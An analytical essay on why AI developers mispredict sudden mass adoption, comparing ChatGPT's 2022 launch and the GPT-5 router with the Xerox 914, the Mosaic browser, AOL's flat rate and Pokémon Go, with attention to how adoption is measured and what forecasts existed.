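# Why AI developers mispredict which releases will trigger sudden mass adoption

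## Capability, packaging and adoption

Most AI releases gain users gradually, but a few gain millions within days. In some of those cases, the model was hardly better than ones the public could already use. The best-known example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022 as a free chat window for an existing kind of model. Developers have often said afterwards that the scale of the response surprised them. Mispredicting adoption also matters outside the company, because a fault can do more harm when more people use the system.

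By August 2025, ChatGPT had offered reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, for almost a year. Users had to pick them from a menu, and *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, points out that fewer than 1% used them on any given day. OpenAI then released GPT-5 with an automatic switcher that decided when a question needed a reasoning model. According to figures from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), the daily share using reasoning models rose from under 1% to 7% of free users, and from 7% to 24% of subscribers to the paid Plus plan. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so even a few percentage points meant millions of people.

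### The basic terms

*Capability* is what a model can do on tests when a competent person prompts it and sets up its tools. GPT-4's reported score in the top 10% of bar exam candidates measures capability. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that this score is weak evidence of whether the model could practise law.

*Packaging* is everything about a release other than the model: the interface, price, default settings and where people find it. The AI company Anthropic changed packaging in January 2026 when it launched Cowork, which Fortune (2026) described as essentially a user-friendly version of Claude Code, the company's tool for programmers.

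*Friction* is the money, effort, skill and waiting it takes to get any use from a system. ChatGPT's model menu added friction. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, even people who switched models often could not tell which one suited which question.

*Latent demand* is the use people would make of an existing capability if friction were lower. Before Cowork existed, people with no programming background were using Claude Code to file taxes and book theatre tickets. Fortune also mentions its use for monitoring tomato plants.

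*Exposure* is how many people a system affects, how often and in what way, including people who never use it. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) describes a Dutch general practitioner, Fleurique Franke, who uses ChatGPT to draft replies to patients at two clinics serving roughly 4,300 people. One user can therefore expose thousands of people to the system.

Latent demand is the hardest of the five to establish because nobody can observe it directly. Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, described it to Platformer as a "product overhang" that Anthropic had sensed before building the tool, meaning that the model could support a better product than any then on sale. OpenAI describes a "capability overhang" between what its tools can do and how typical people use them. It estimates that a user at the 95th percentile uses seven times as much of the models' reasoning as the median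 user. Both are on the Plus plan, so the subscription price cannot explain the difference.

The analyst Benedict Evans, whom Willison (2026) quotes, suspects that talk of this gap is a way to avoid admitting that OpenAI lacks clear product-market fit (a product that enough people want in its present form). This is a serious objection, because a median user may have fewer hard questions than a heavy one, and unused capability does not prove that anyone is waiting for it. People who put up with a programmer's tool to do their taxes are much better evidence of demand, because they had already gone to great trouble for something they wanted.

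### Measuring adoption

An *adoption discontinuity* is a rise in use, within days or weeks, far above what the earlier trend implied. If a product has *U* users and has been growing by a factor of *g* each week, the trend implies *U* × *g*ᵏ users after *k* weeks. The size of the discontinuity is the actual number of users divided by that figure. For example, a product with one million users and growth of 2% a week should have about 1.08 million after four weeks. If it has five million, use is 4.6 times the trend. There is no agreed ratio above which a rise counts as a discontinuity. A new product has no earlier trend, so the nearest substitute is earlier use of the same model through other channels, or the record of the developer's previous launches.

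Growing fast, or faster than another company, does not by itself meet the definition. A widely shared chart compares ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users in about two months, with Facebook, Netflix and others that grew more slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor object that social networks are of little use until other people join, that Spotify began as an invitation-only service, and that Netflix launched with a limited catalogue and a subscription fee. The chart also stops at two months, and by their account ChatGPT took roughly another year to reach 200 million users.

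Measured adoption also depends on what the analyst counts. Sign-ups count everyone who tried a product, weekly user figures count those who came back recently, intensity measures how much they used it, and revenue measures how much customers paid. In the survey behind *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), 63.5% of respondents had used generative AI at some point, 51.8% had used it for work and 37.4% had used it in the preceding week. The adoption rate from this survey is therefore 1.7 times as high if the analyst counts everyone who has ever used generative AI instead of those who used it in the past week.

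Intensity of use varies even more. In *Generative AI in Higher Education*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that 82.5% of surveyed students at Middlebury College in Vermont used generative AI for their studies, but only 10.6% did so daily or almost daily, while 23.5% did so a few times a semester. Groups with more adopters don't necessarily use the tools more heavily. *Generative AI in K-12 Classrooms* (2026) compares American school districts whose teachers had access to the assistant Colleague AI. The district where 57% of teachers had adopted it had the lowest median number of sessions per teacher, and two districts with adoption near 50% had the highest.

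Total usage can also hide the difference between new customers arriving and existing customers using a product more. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI staff and paid academic collaborators, tracked the volume of text that ChatGPT produced for corporate customers. Between June 2025 and March 2026, that volume grew about sevenfold overall and about fourfold among firms that were already customers in June. From a starting volume of 1, the total therefore rose by about 6, of which existing customers added about 3. About half of the growth thus came from heavier use by existing customers, which a count of customers would have missed, and the other half came from new ones.

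Revenue can lag far behind all of these. Evans estimates that at least 90% of ChatGPT users do not pay. When use of a free product surges, costs rise before revenue does. Kahn (2023) reported in *The inside story of ChatGPT* that Altman estimated each chat cost OpenAI a few cents in computing, and that the company's internal documents projected revenue of just under $30 million for 2022 and a net loss of $544.5 million.

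Two measures of adoption can move in opposite directions. OpenAI's router raised the use of reasoning models, but it also made people wait, sometimes for minutes. The Decoder, citing a person familiar with the matter, reported that the router hurt the number of daily users, which OpenAI treats as a key measure of success. OpenAI later withdrew the router for free users, citing user feedback.

None of the four measures captures productive use, meaning use that changes what a person or firm gets done. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of their firms were actively using AI. Yet nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity at their own firm over the previous three years, according to the paper's revised abstract. The responses date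 from November 2025 to January 2026, so they do not cover the stronger models released since, and executives may overlook small gains. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years.

Better packaging cannot shorten some delays in adoption, such as regulatory review. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, coding assistants became widespread among software developers within one to four years of release, while medical systems that match human diagnosticians in research settings often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, clinical integration and physician training.

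### Evidence of what developers expected

Judging whether a developer mispredicted a surge requires knowing what it predicted and which event the prediction concerned, since a forecaster can be right about one event and wrong about another. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it measurably affects society.

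The best evidence is a recorded bet, or any dated forecast precise enough for someone else to score, because it predates the outcome and nobody can revise it. In 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo published an essay, "What 2026 looks like", that was detailed enough to check line by line. Narayanan and Kapoor, who disagree with Kokotajlo about much else, judged its technical predictions eerily accurate and its social ones mostly wrong in direction, and they report that he conceded the second point. Developers seldom record forecasts this easy to check about their own launches.

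The server capacity a company reserves before a launch is also evidence of how much demand it expected, because reserving machines commits money and the engineers have little reason to tell people what they want to hear. But a company that expected heavy demand may still have reserved too little capacity because chips were scarce or its budget was fixed. An overloaded service at launch therefore does not prove that the company underestimated demand.

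Growth plans are weaker evidence of what a developer expected, because managers write them partly to persuade investors and staff, and often set targets they only hope to meet. Their dates also matter. The documents Kahn described forecast revenue of $200 million for 2023 and more than $1 billion for 2024, but those forecasts already counted on ChatGPT to draw in customers, so they can't show what OpenAI expected before it launched the chatbot.

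The last and most common kind of evidence is insiders' later accounts. About six weeks after ChatGPT's launch, Altman told an audience that he "would have expected maybe one order of magnitude less of everything". OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) described the company as "shocked by how quickly" people took up the product. Knowing the outcome biases such accounts, in either direction. People tend to remember having expected a result, which would make them understate their surprise. But founders also benefit from saying that public enthusiasm exceeded their plans, and surprise can excuse an overloaded service. Altman's remark was about hype in general and gives no number of users, so it can't be used to calculate the size of the error. When such an account is the only surviving evidence, it supports the claim that a developer was surprised but gives little indication of how much.

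### Five questions for each case

A surge by itself does not reveal its cause. Five questions help to separate packaging from the alternatives:

1. What changed in the release?
2. What stayed fixed?
3. What did the developer forecast, and how good is the evidence for that forecast?
4. What happened, and by which measure of adoption?
5. Which rival explanation remains: a better model, publicity or timing?

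The GPT-5 router does only moderately well on them. The default and the model changed on the same day. ChatGPT already had reasoning models, and Plus subscribers could choose them. Altman's figures report outcomes without an earlier forecast to compare them with, so the case is evidence about friction, not misprediction. The figures give the share of users who used reasoning models each day. Launch publicity affects this share less than a headcount because it adds people to both the numerator and the denominator. A better model may have contributed to the rise, though probably only a little, because software was now making the choice instead of the user. That also makes the rise an odd sort of adoption, since the Knight First Amendment Institute essay defines adoption as a decision to use a technology, and many of these people made no such decision.

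A better model may explain a sudden rise in adoption even when its gains on tests are small. *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026) sets out a theoretical model in which a worker divides limited time and attention between doing tasks and supervising an AI tool. The worker adopts the tool when it is good at whatever is scarce in that job. A slight improvement is enough to persuade workers who were nearly indifferent, so if there are many of them at once, a small gain in capability produces a large jump in use. This explanation is weaker if the same model was already available in another form and few people used it. Without such a period, the effects of packaging and capability are hard to tell apart.

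Contractor and Reyes suggest that adoption is fastest when one cheap interface replaces several separate tools, even if AI adds no new capability. In their survey, academic use of AI at Middlebury rose from under 10% before spring 2023 to over 80% within two years of ChatGPT's release. Students already had Grammarly for proofreading, SparkNotes for summaries and Stack Overflow for help with code. But the survey is descriptive, and the models improved considerably over the same two years, so it cannot show how much of the rise was due to the single interface.

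Publicity brings in curious people who try a product and leave, so the number still active some weeks later is more informative than the number who signed up. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Threads, a social network that at first grew at least as fast as ChatGPT by drawing on Instagram's existing users, but then became "something of a dud".

Chatterji and colleagues found that corporate use of ChatGPT accelerated in early 2026 among all groups of customers, whether they had joined recently or two years earlier. This rules out the usual growth in use as firms gain experience, because that would have reached each group at a different date. Something affected all of these customers at once, but the date alone cannot show whether it was a better model, a new feature or a wave of press coverage.

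## Four earlier technologies: the Xerox 914, the Mosaic browser, AOL's flat rate and Pokémon Go

The five questions apply equally well to products without AI, if capability means what a machine or network could do for a competent user. The Xerox 914, the Mosaic browser, AOL and Pokémon Go all spread quickly after a change in price, interface or brand. In some of these cases the technology improved at the same time, and there is a record of what the developers expected for only some of them.

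### The Xerox 914

In 1959 Haloid, an American company later renamed Xerox, introduced the 914, the first automatic office copier to work on plain paper. Competing copiers sold for about $300, while the 914 cost an estimated $2,000 just to manufacture. Haloid looked for a partner to bring it to market, but Eastman Kodak, General Electric and IBM all declined. According to Visintin, even these experienced companies thought its better performance could not justify a price roughly ten times that of other machines.

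The consultancy Arthur D. Little assessed the Xerox 914 for a prospective partner and concluded that it "has no future in the office-copying-equipment market". rayna.pages.dev's *Chesbrough & Rosenbloom (2002)*, a summary of a business-school paper on Xerox, quotes this verdict and gives the output of a typical office machine as 15 to 20 copies a day. Offices had never made many copies. In survival8's *The fast and incredible rise of Xerox* (2023), a grandson of the office-machine maker A. B. Dick says that a businessman in 1887 who wanted five copies had a clerk make them. The first buyers of his grandfather's duplicating machine were mostly churches, schools and Boy Scout troops.

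Haloid went ahead alone and offered the 914 on a lease. For $95 a month, a customer got the copier, full service and 2,000 copies. Each further copy cost 4 cents, and the customer could cancel with 15 days' notice. That allowance was about 100 copies per working day, at least five times what a typical machine produced, so an office that copied no more than before would never have paid the per-copy charge.

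Most offices evidently changed their habits, since Strategyzer's *Xerox business model* puts the 914's average at 2,000 copies a day. Customers also paid about 5 cents a copy for paper and toner, according to Knowledge (XXG), an online encyclopedia. An average customer's bill for a month of 20 working days would therefore have been:

- lease, including the first 2,000 copies: $95
- 38,000 further copies at 4 cents: $1,520
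- paper and toner for 40,000 copies at 5 cents: $2,000
- total: $3,615, or about 9 cents a copy

An office making only 20 copies a day would have paid $115, or about 29 cents a copy.

Haloid had even more reason to want heavy users. The $95 monthly lease alone would have taken 21 months to cover the cost of making a machine, before any repairs. The average customer above paid $1,615 a month in lease and copy charges, which would have covered that cost in less than six weeks. Customers could leave at 15 days' notice, so the lease made sense only if copying rose well above its old level. Haloid must therefore have expected more use than the consultants did, but the lease terms do not show how much more.

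DiDIY's *Looking back* reports that copying grew from 20 million copies in the mid-1950s to 9.5 billion in 1964 and 14 billion in 1966. The source is weak, and it wrongly dates the lease plan to 1966, but the increase would be enormous even if its figures were far off. The growth took years, however, so it was not an adoption discontinuity.

The lease may account for much of the 914's growth. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom argue in *The role of the business model in capturing value from innovation* that a successful business model "unlocks latent value from a technology". The 914 supports their argument, since customers leased the same copier that three large companies had turned down. Few offices would have paid the purchase price, $27,500 or $29,500 depending on the account, to find out whether they wanted more copies. The higher price equals about 26 years of basic lease payments.

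But the 914 was also a much better machine than its rivals. Time magazine reported that it copied onto ordinary paper "without muss, fuss, delay or extensive training of an operator". The better machine and the new price plan arrived together, so nobody can say how much of the copying each caused. Xerox clearly believed that billing affected use. Its later 420 model was a 914 with a new meter, which technicians often fitted on the customer's premises. Xerox Nostalgia's *Xerox 420* (2024) explains that the new billing scheme was meant to encourage customers to copy in volume.

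### The Mosaic browser

The web existed for more than two years before Mosaic. Tim Berners-Lee, the web's inventor, wrote the first browser in 1990 at CERN, the European physics laboratory, but it ran only on NeXT computers, which were rare. CERN would not pay for other versions, so the web team invited volunteers to write them. Eight responded, and two of their browsers, Viola and Midas, were the most popular until Mosaic overtook them, according to the Computer History Museum's *Browsers*.

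In 1993, the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois released Mosaic, a browser that Marc Andreessen and Eric Bina had written there. Mosaic used the web's existing pages and the existing rules for sending them between computers, and most of its features for beginners were not new. NCSA's history quotes an assessment that earlier browsers "already included many of the features aimed at making the software easy".

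The most visible change was that pictures appeared inside the page. In earlier browsers, a reader clicked on a text link and the picture opened in a separate window. Cybercultural's *1993* recounts that in February 1993 Andreessen proposed a new tag, a short piece of code that tells the browser to draw the picture there. This was an important change, but only to the interface, since readers could already get the same pictures. The University of Illinois News Bureau suggests that it was Mosaic's graphics that really caught the public's imagination.

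Mosaic was also easier to get running. Wikipedia's *Mosaic (web browser)* attributes its popularity to its simple installation, reliability, Windows version and interface. According to Farquhar, a technology blogger, the browser reached university Unix laboratories in early 1993 and ordinary PCs and Macs that autumn. People with home computers then no longer needed a specialist machine to use it.

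Web traffic grew by 341,634% in 1993, or about 3,400-fold, according to a timeline in the University of Chicago's *World Wide Web*. Traffic on Gopher, an older system that organised documents in menus, grew by 997%, or about 11-fold. Gopher ran on the same internet, so its growth gives a rough idea of how much of the web's growth came from the internet's own expansion. Allowing for that, web traffic still grew about 300-fold.

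There were fewer new users than these figures suggest. The web started from almost nothing, so any percentage increase looks huge. A page with pictures also sends more data than a page of text, so traffic rises even if the same people read the same number of pages. The web's code became open source in 1993, the same year as Mosaic, which made it easier to build on. An annual total cannot separate the effect of that change from the effect of the browser.

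If Mosaic's developers forecast how widely it would be used, the forecast does not appear to have survived. When Andreessen proposed the image tag to other browser developers, he wrote that "we'll at least be using it internally". This suggests he was unsure whether they would adopt it, but he was writing about one feature and did not estimate the number of users.

### AOL's flat rate

America Online, or AOL, was the largest online service in the United States in 1996. A member's computer dialled one of the company's modems and occupied it until the member logged off, so the number of modems limited how many people could be online at once.

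AOL's standard plan cost $9.95 a month for five hours and $2.95 for each additional hour, as the Southeast Missourian's *Business memo new pricing plan* (1996) reported. From December 1996, members could get unlimited time online for $19.95 a month. AOL planned to move members to the new plan automatically unless they opted out, according to CNNfn's *AOL pricing draws fire* (1996). The telephone company AT&T had already announced unlimited internet access at the same price, as Time's *AT&T Rewires the Net* reported.

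The new plan saved money only for members who spent more than about 8.4 hours a month online. According to reports from the time, collected on a Columbia University web page, two thirds of members spent five hours or less online in May 1996. Their bills would double unless they kept the old plan.

In October, AOL set a target of 800,000 new members for the last quarter of 1996, and it signed up 1.24 million, according to *Fool Conference Call Synopsis* (Wettlaufer, 1997), a summary of the company's call with investors. AOL also expected each member to use the service more. A spokesman said in *AMERICA OFF-line* (Krendl), an article in Harvard's student newspaper, that the company had planned for usage to rise by 50% but that it had doubled.

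AOL had tested flat prices before it switched to a flat rate, including in the 20/20 plan it introduced in June 1996. The tests showed that members would like a flat rate, but AOL said the growth that followed was far greater than the tests had suggested. The company added about 60,000 modems in the second half of the year. By December it could serve about 250,000 people at once, up from 146,000 in September, but that was only about 3% of its 8 million members.

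Together, AOL members spent an average of 46 million hours a month online between July and September, then 102 million in December and 125 million in January. Some of this growth began before the price changed, and AOL attributed it partly to new software and heavier marketing. The total for October to December was about 215 million hours, so October and November averaged about 56 million each. If use had kept growing at that earlier pace, about 9% a month, it would have reached roughly 64 million hours in December. Actual use was 1.6 times that trend in December and 1.8 times in January. Busy signals kept many people from connecting, so demand was probably higher still.

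Some callers heard busy signals for hours. On 29 January 1997, AOL settled with 36 state attorneys general, several of whom had threatened to sue. Members received a full refund for any month in which they had connected for less than two hours. Those who had used less than eight hours over December and January got half their money back, and those who had used between eight and 15 hours got a quarter. The Roanoke Times' *Swamped AOL to Offer Refunds* (1997) reported that AOL also agreed to stop advertising for a month and to make cancelling easier. The company estimated that refunds would cost about $24 million, far less than the $350 million it planned to spend on more capacity.

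The overload also affected non-members. Krendl reported that between 2,000 and 3,000 messages from Harvard to AOL addresses were stuck in a queue, and the university's computer staff blamed AOL's mail servers.

### Why a zero marginal price raises use per member

AOL's flat rate brought in new members, but most of the extra hours came from members using the service more. Membership grew by 19% during the quarter, while hours in December were 2.2 times the summer monthly average, so hours per member must have risen by roughly 85%.

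A monthly fee and an hourly charge affect different decisions. People decide whether to join by comparing the month's total bill with what the service is worth to them. Once they join, they decide whether to stay online by comparing the value of the next hour with its price, which economists call the marginal price.

Suppose a member values the first hour of the month at $5 and each later hour at 20 cents less than the one before. At $2.95 an hour, the member stops after 11 hours, because the 12th would be worth only $2.80. If extra hours are free, the member stays online for 25 hours, after which another would be worth nothing. Use more than doubles, with no change in the number of members.

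People seem to dislike metered prices more than this simple model implies. A trial called INDEX, described in Odlyzko's *The history of communications and its implications for the Internet*, gave 56 people a week of free internet access and then charged them per megabyte, at prices that varied from week to week. In the free week they averaged 193 megabytes. At prices below 1 cent a megabyte the average fell to 143, and between 1 and 2 cents it fell to 64. Yet 200 megabytes a week would have cost only $4 even at 2 cents a megabyte.

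Odlyzko attributes this to a dislike of metering itself, because people would normally react much less to such small sums. But the free week always came first, so some participants may have downloaded extra material before the charges began. The average at each price is also noisy, because it comes from about 14 person-weeks.

Telephone experiments in the 1970s suggest why people dislike metered pricing. The Bell System, which then ran most American telephone service, offered customers cheaper plans that charged for local calls beyond a small allowance. Most customers kept their flat rate. Even among those who made almost no calls and would have saved the most by switching, more than 60% typically kept it. Investigators found that customers feared an unexpectedly large bill, overestimated how much they used the phone, and disliked deciding whether each call was worth its price. Removing the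 meter also removes the need to make that decision, so it reduces effort as well as the price of each use.

Some of AOL's members felt the same way. One complained to the company's chief executive, Steve Case, that hourly charges were cheating her. When he told her that the flat rate would cost her more at her level of use, she said she did not care.

The comparison with France supports the view that pricing drove AOL's increase. French internet users paid by the minute for local calls. Between September 1997 and January 2000, residential users there grew from 0.4 million to about 3 million, but their average time online rose only from 15 to 16 minutes a day. AOL members averaged 14 minutes a day in the quarter before the flat rate, 40 a year later and 64 by early 2000. Newcomers in France may have been lighter users who held the average down, so the gap probably overstates the effect of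 price.

Use of other services also changed when their pricing did. When customers of Lexis-Nexis, a database of legal documents and news, moved from metered charges to a fixed annual fee, their use rose by a factor of 2.5 on average. In Britain, calls per telephone line fell by about a third when the Post Office began charging for local calls in 1920.

### Pokémon Go

Niantic, a games company that began inside Google, released Pokémon Go in July 2016. It had already made Ingress, another phone game played by walking to real places. Niantic turned those places, called portals in Ingress, into the new game's gyms and PokéStops, as Nintendo Life's *Niantic CEO explains how mapping works in Pokémon GO* (2016) reports. Ingress players had proposed about 15 million portals and Niantic had approved about 5 million, according to SegmentNext. The new game also drew on the engineering Niantic had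 done for Ingress over the previous four years.

The most obvious change from Ingress to Pokémon Go was the Pokémon brand. Ingress passed 14 million downloads after three years, according to Niantic (2016). Pokémon Go passed 100 million in 30 days, as Vice's *Success and Server Distress* reported. That is more than 250 times Ingress's average monthly download rate.

Niantic based its plans for Pokémon Go on more than the earlier game's figures. Its marketing chief told MCV's *What's next for Pokémon Go* that the announcement and trailer in September 2015 had drawn an enthusiastic response. Niantic projected 50 million monthly users but expected to reach that number through steady growth. Not all of the 100 million downloads in the first month represent active players, so its estimate of the eventual audience may have been fairly close, but players arrived far sooner than it had forecast.

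*Bringing Pokémon GO to life on Google Cloud* (Stone, 2016), by a Google engineer who worked on the launch, reports that traffic to the game's database reached 50 times the expected level. The planners' worst case was about 5 times. Demand passed Niantic's expectations within 15 minutes of the first release, in Australia and New Zealand.

Niantic's technology chief, Phil Keslin, gave a matching account in DCD's *Keeping Pokémon Go going*. He said the company had reserved computing capacity for the worst case, which is evidence that it made the forecast before launch. Australia and New Zealand were supposed to account for 4% of total expected traffic. After one day, their traffic had reached half of the worst case. By Google's figures, that was 2.5 times the total expected traffic, or about 60 times the forecast for those two countries.

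*Managing Load*, another account by Google's engineers, describes the starting figure as Niantic's "most optimistic" traffic estimate instead of its target, and says that Niantic tested its systems at five times that level. If this version is right, Niantic's ordinary forecast was even lower, and actual traffic exceeded it by a factor of more than 50. In both accounts, actual traffic was about ten times the highest level Niantic had prepared for.

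The factor of 50 is a good measure of the load on the system, but it does not mean that 50 times as many people played as Niantic expected. When the game's servers failed, players' phones automatically resent their requests, often at the same moment. At one point these retries pushed traffic to 20 times its previous peak. But the monitoring systems also missed requests that the overloaded servers had refused. When Niantic and Google changed how they handled incoming traffic, they found that true demand was 200% higher than they had observed.

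Google also had a commercial reason to tell the story, because a huge, unforeseen surge made its cloud service look good. DCD pointed out that speakers at a Google event did not mention how often the game failed in its first weeks and months. Both are reasons to doubt the claims of smooth recovery more than the forecast, since Niantic had no obvious reason to make the forecast look so wrong.

The surge depended heavily on publicity and on people's affection for Pokémon. Vice reported that the number of daily players in Britain fell 97%, from a peak of 1.7 million to 53,000 in December 2016. Even so, millions of people had played a location game within weeks, whereas Ingress had stayed comparatively small for years. The case shows how much a familiar brand can add to an existing kind of product, but it doesn't show how many of those players wanted a location game for its own sake.

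### Forecast errors and surges without forecasts

Pokémon Go is the clearest documented case of a developer's error. Niantic estimated the traffic it expected, multiplied that by five for a worst case and reserved machines to match. Several people involved later gave the same numbers. The forecast was furthest off for the first weeks, and less so for the total number of people who would eventually play.

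AOL's error is also well documented, although it was much smaller. New membership was about 1.55 times the October target, and the company's spokesman said use had doubled when AOL had expected it to rise by half. AOL had a motive to emphasise its surprise, since the attorneys general accused it of selling a service it could not deliver, but its modem purchases are consistent with the lower forecast. The modest error did lasting damage because AOL needed months to install enough modems, whereas Google could give Niantic more computing capacity within days.

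The consultants and the companies that declined to become partners made the documented error about the Xerox 914. Haloid bet on the copier, and its lease terms suggest that it foresaw at least some of the growth in copying. Web traffic rose sharply after the Mosaic browser appeared, but without a forecast from its developers, there is no evidence that they mispredicted the rise.

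## ChatGPT in November 2022: an existing model in a free chat window

Before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, some of its employees bet on how many people would use it. Most of the guesses that reporters later learned of were in the tens of thousands or lower. A million people signed up in five days. The model behind it was a retuned version of one that software developers had been able to use for most of that year. The launch therefore largely changed how people could use the model, rather than the model itself, though the extent to which this is true depends on what the retuning did.

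### The decision to release it

OpenAI started building the chatbot in early 2022 to improve its language models. GPT-3, which it released in 2020, often failed to produce what a user wanted. Kahn reports that one team hoped to fix this with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Conversation seemed a good setting for it because a person's replies show whether the last answer was good.

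Early testers were less enthusiastic about the chatbot than OpenAI had hoped. According to Greg Brockman, the company's president, they were unsure what to talk to it about. OpenAI turned to expert chatbots for particular professions, but lacked the right data to train them. A February 2023 Forbes article, quoted in Willison (2025), reported that Altman and colleagues shelved the general chatbot in the autumn, then revived it in November after the specialised ones had failed to catch on inside the company.

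OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4 in early 2023, along with a few chatbots. In mid-November 2022, an executive instead told staff to release a chatbot based on an older model to the public, free, in two weeks. This confused some of them, because GPT-4 was much stronger and nearly ready. According to a New York Times article that Khaleej Times reprinted, some executives worried that a rival would bring out a chatbot first, and they thought feedback on an old model would help them improve the new one. ChatGPT went online 13 days after the instruction.

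The people who built ChatGPT remember more of a debate. In The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), they recall that some colleagues wanted to wait for GPT-4 or a more polished product, and that the team considered a narrower tool for meetings, writing or coding. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, argued for keeping it general and, with Altman, for releasing it early. Two team members credit Schulman with the deciding vote. Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT* reports that some staff doubted the chatbot was ready.

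Fear of a rival's chatbot suggests that executives expected such a product to attract attention, but not necessarily millions of users. A company courting investors and researchers could have lost standing by coming second, even if the audience was small. OpenAI was raising money at the time, though it told Kahn that the timing of the release was a coincidence.

### What developers could already use

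OpenAI offered its models to software developers through an application programming interface, or API, which lets a program send text to a model and receive the model's reply. Three kinds of model came before ChatGPT:

- GPT-3 (2020) continued whatever text it received. To get a useful result, people often had to write an elaborate prompt with several worked examples.
- InstructGPT (January 2022) could follow a direct request, because OpenAI had tuned it on people's judgements of its answers.
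- GPT-3.5, an updated family of models, reached developers some months before ChatGPT.

Schulman described the step from prompting to instructions in an interview with Patel (2024), which TwinMind summarized automatically in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*. The detail about worked examples comes from that summary.

The MIT Technology Review article *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023) gives the fullest account of what OpenAI then changed, based on interviews with four of the people involved. Liam Fedus, a scientist on the project, said the team fine-tuned ChatGPT from the same language model as InstructGPT, using a similar method. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples. People marked which of two responses they preferred, and OpenAI used those preferences to adjust the model.

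ChatGPT's training added conversational data. Raters rewarded the model for asking a follow-up question when a request was unclear, for making clear that it was an AI, and for refusing tasks it was not supposed to do. Fedus said that the conversational data "had a big positive impact". Yet according to Schulman, the models' scores on standard tests did not differ substantially. Jan Leike, who led the team working to make AI do what its users want, said the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year.

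OpenAI had never pitched its earlier language models to the general public. ChatGPT's web page let anyone open an account, type a question in ordinary language and correct the answer in the next message. Joining and sending messages were both free, whereas AOL's flat rate had removed only the charge for additional use. According to The Verge, some people on Reddit were shocked that ChatGPT was free. OpenAI announced a $20 monthly subscription about two months after the launch, so all the growth up to then came while ChatGPT was free.

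Within weeks of the release, OpenAI began updating the model in response to complaints, including that its answers were too wordy. Adoption in the first five days is therefore better evidence of the effect of packaging than adoption in the first two months.

### The bets and the servers

The three published accounts of the bets differ. Willison (2023) quotes an Atlantic article in which an employee recalled a betting pool on the number of users in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000.

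Karen Hao, who co-wrote that article, told the story differently in her book *Empire of AI* (2025). In the book, staff bet the night before the launch on how many people would try ChatGPT by the end of the weekend, with guesses ranging from a few thousand to tens of thousands. The 100,000 figure is the number of users the infrastructure team set aside server capacity for, to be safe.

The Verge describes a poll on OpenAI's internal Slack about how many users ChatGPT would attract. Most guesses ran from 10,000 to 50,000. Someone suggested that it might reach a million, and others replied that this was wildly optimistic.

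OpenAI's staff may have bet more than once, or someone retelling the story may have mistaken a server figure for a bet. The disagreement matters less than it seems. ChatGPT launched on a Wednesday, so "the first week", "the end of the weekend" and "five days" cover nearly the same period. A million sign-ups was ten times the top guess in the Atlantic's account and 20 to 100 times the usual guesses in the Slack poll, and only the lone optimist came close.

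If Hao's version is right, the server capacity is better evidence of what OpenAI expected than the bets are, and OpenAI underestimated demand by about as much as Niantic did with Pokémon Go. The comparison is loose, because the million people who signed up over five days were not all online at once.

OpenAI's actions at the time fit a low forecast. It announced ChatGPT with a blog post and a single tweet from Altman. According to the Atlantic article, many employees who had not worked on it, including some in safety roles, did not notice the launch. Nick Turley, the head of the product, told The Verge that he would not have released it just before the winter holidays had he known it would be a big deal. He had planned to come back after the break and look at what people wanted from it.

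Users in Japan crashed the site within hours, while the researchers slept, which also supports the claim that OpenAI had forecast low demand. The later outages don't support it, because ChatGPT was still running out of processing power two months on, when OpenAI knew how popular it was.

### What insiders said, before and after

Almost everything OpenAI's leaders have said about their expectations dates from after the launch. Brockman told Kahn that he had been among the doubters, and he told Forbes, "None of us were that enamored by it." Schulman was more hopeful. He told Heaven that he had expected people to find ChatGPT intuitive and expected it to gain a following, but not "this level of mainstream popularity". The two men evidently disagreed about the product, but neither claims to have foreseen how popular it would become.

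Altman's launch announcement is an exception. He correctly predicted that "language interfaces are going to be a big deal", and in the same thread called ChatGPT an early demo with many limitations. But he didn't predict how many people would use it or when, and he may have had later products in mind.

OpenAI also had data from a prototype it had shared with about 50 friends and relatives. Turley emailed each of them daily to ask how they were getting on. Fedus recalls that about 10% of them, or about five people, used it every day. Two of the testers, both company founders, had it open for 12 to 16 hours a day.

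Daily use by one tester in ten looked like weak interest at the time, but it may have been a strong result for a new kind of product. Daily use was about as rare among the Middlebury students, most of whom had adopted generative AI. The samples differ, though, and the testers were friends who got a daily email from the product's manager, which put some pressure on them to use it.

Accounts of the testing also differ. Brockman told Kahn that testers had not embraced the chatbot, while Fedus and Schulman told Heaven that the tests had gone well. The three may have had different groups of testers in mind. The Verge reports that the team only later came to see the 10% as a sign of staying power. In any case, a test with fifty acquaintances was a poor guide to how many strangers would use the chatbot. The staff who judged the results also used such models every day, which may have made this one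 seem dull to them.

### Thirty million users or 100 million

The widely repeated figure of 100 million users in two months came from outside OpenAI. Teo's *ChatGPT just turned one* attributes it to the data firm Similarweb, which estimated that more than 100 million people had opened ChatGPT's website. The bank UBS concluded that no consumer app had ever grown faster.

At about the same time, two people who knew OpenAI's own figures gave the New York Times a much lower number. According to the article, which Khaleej Times carried, ChatGPT had more than 30 million users and roughly 5 million visits a day.

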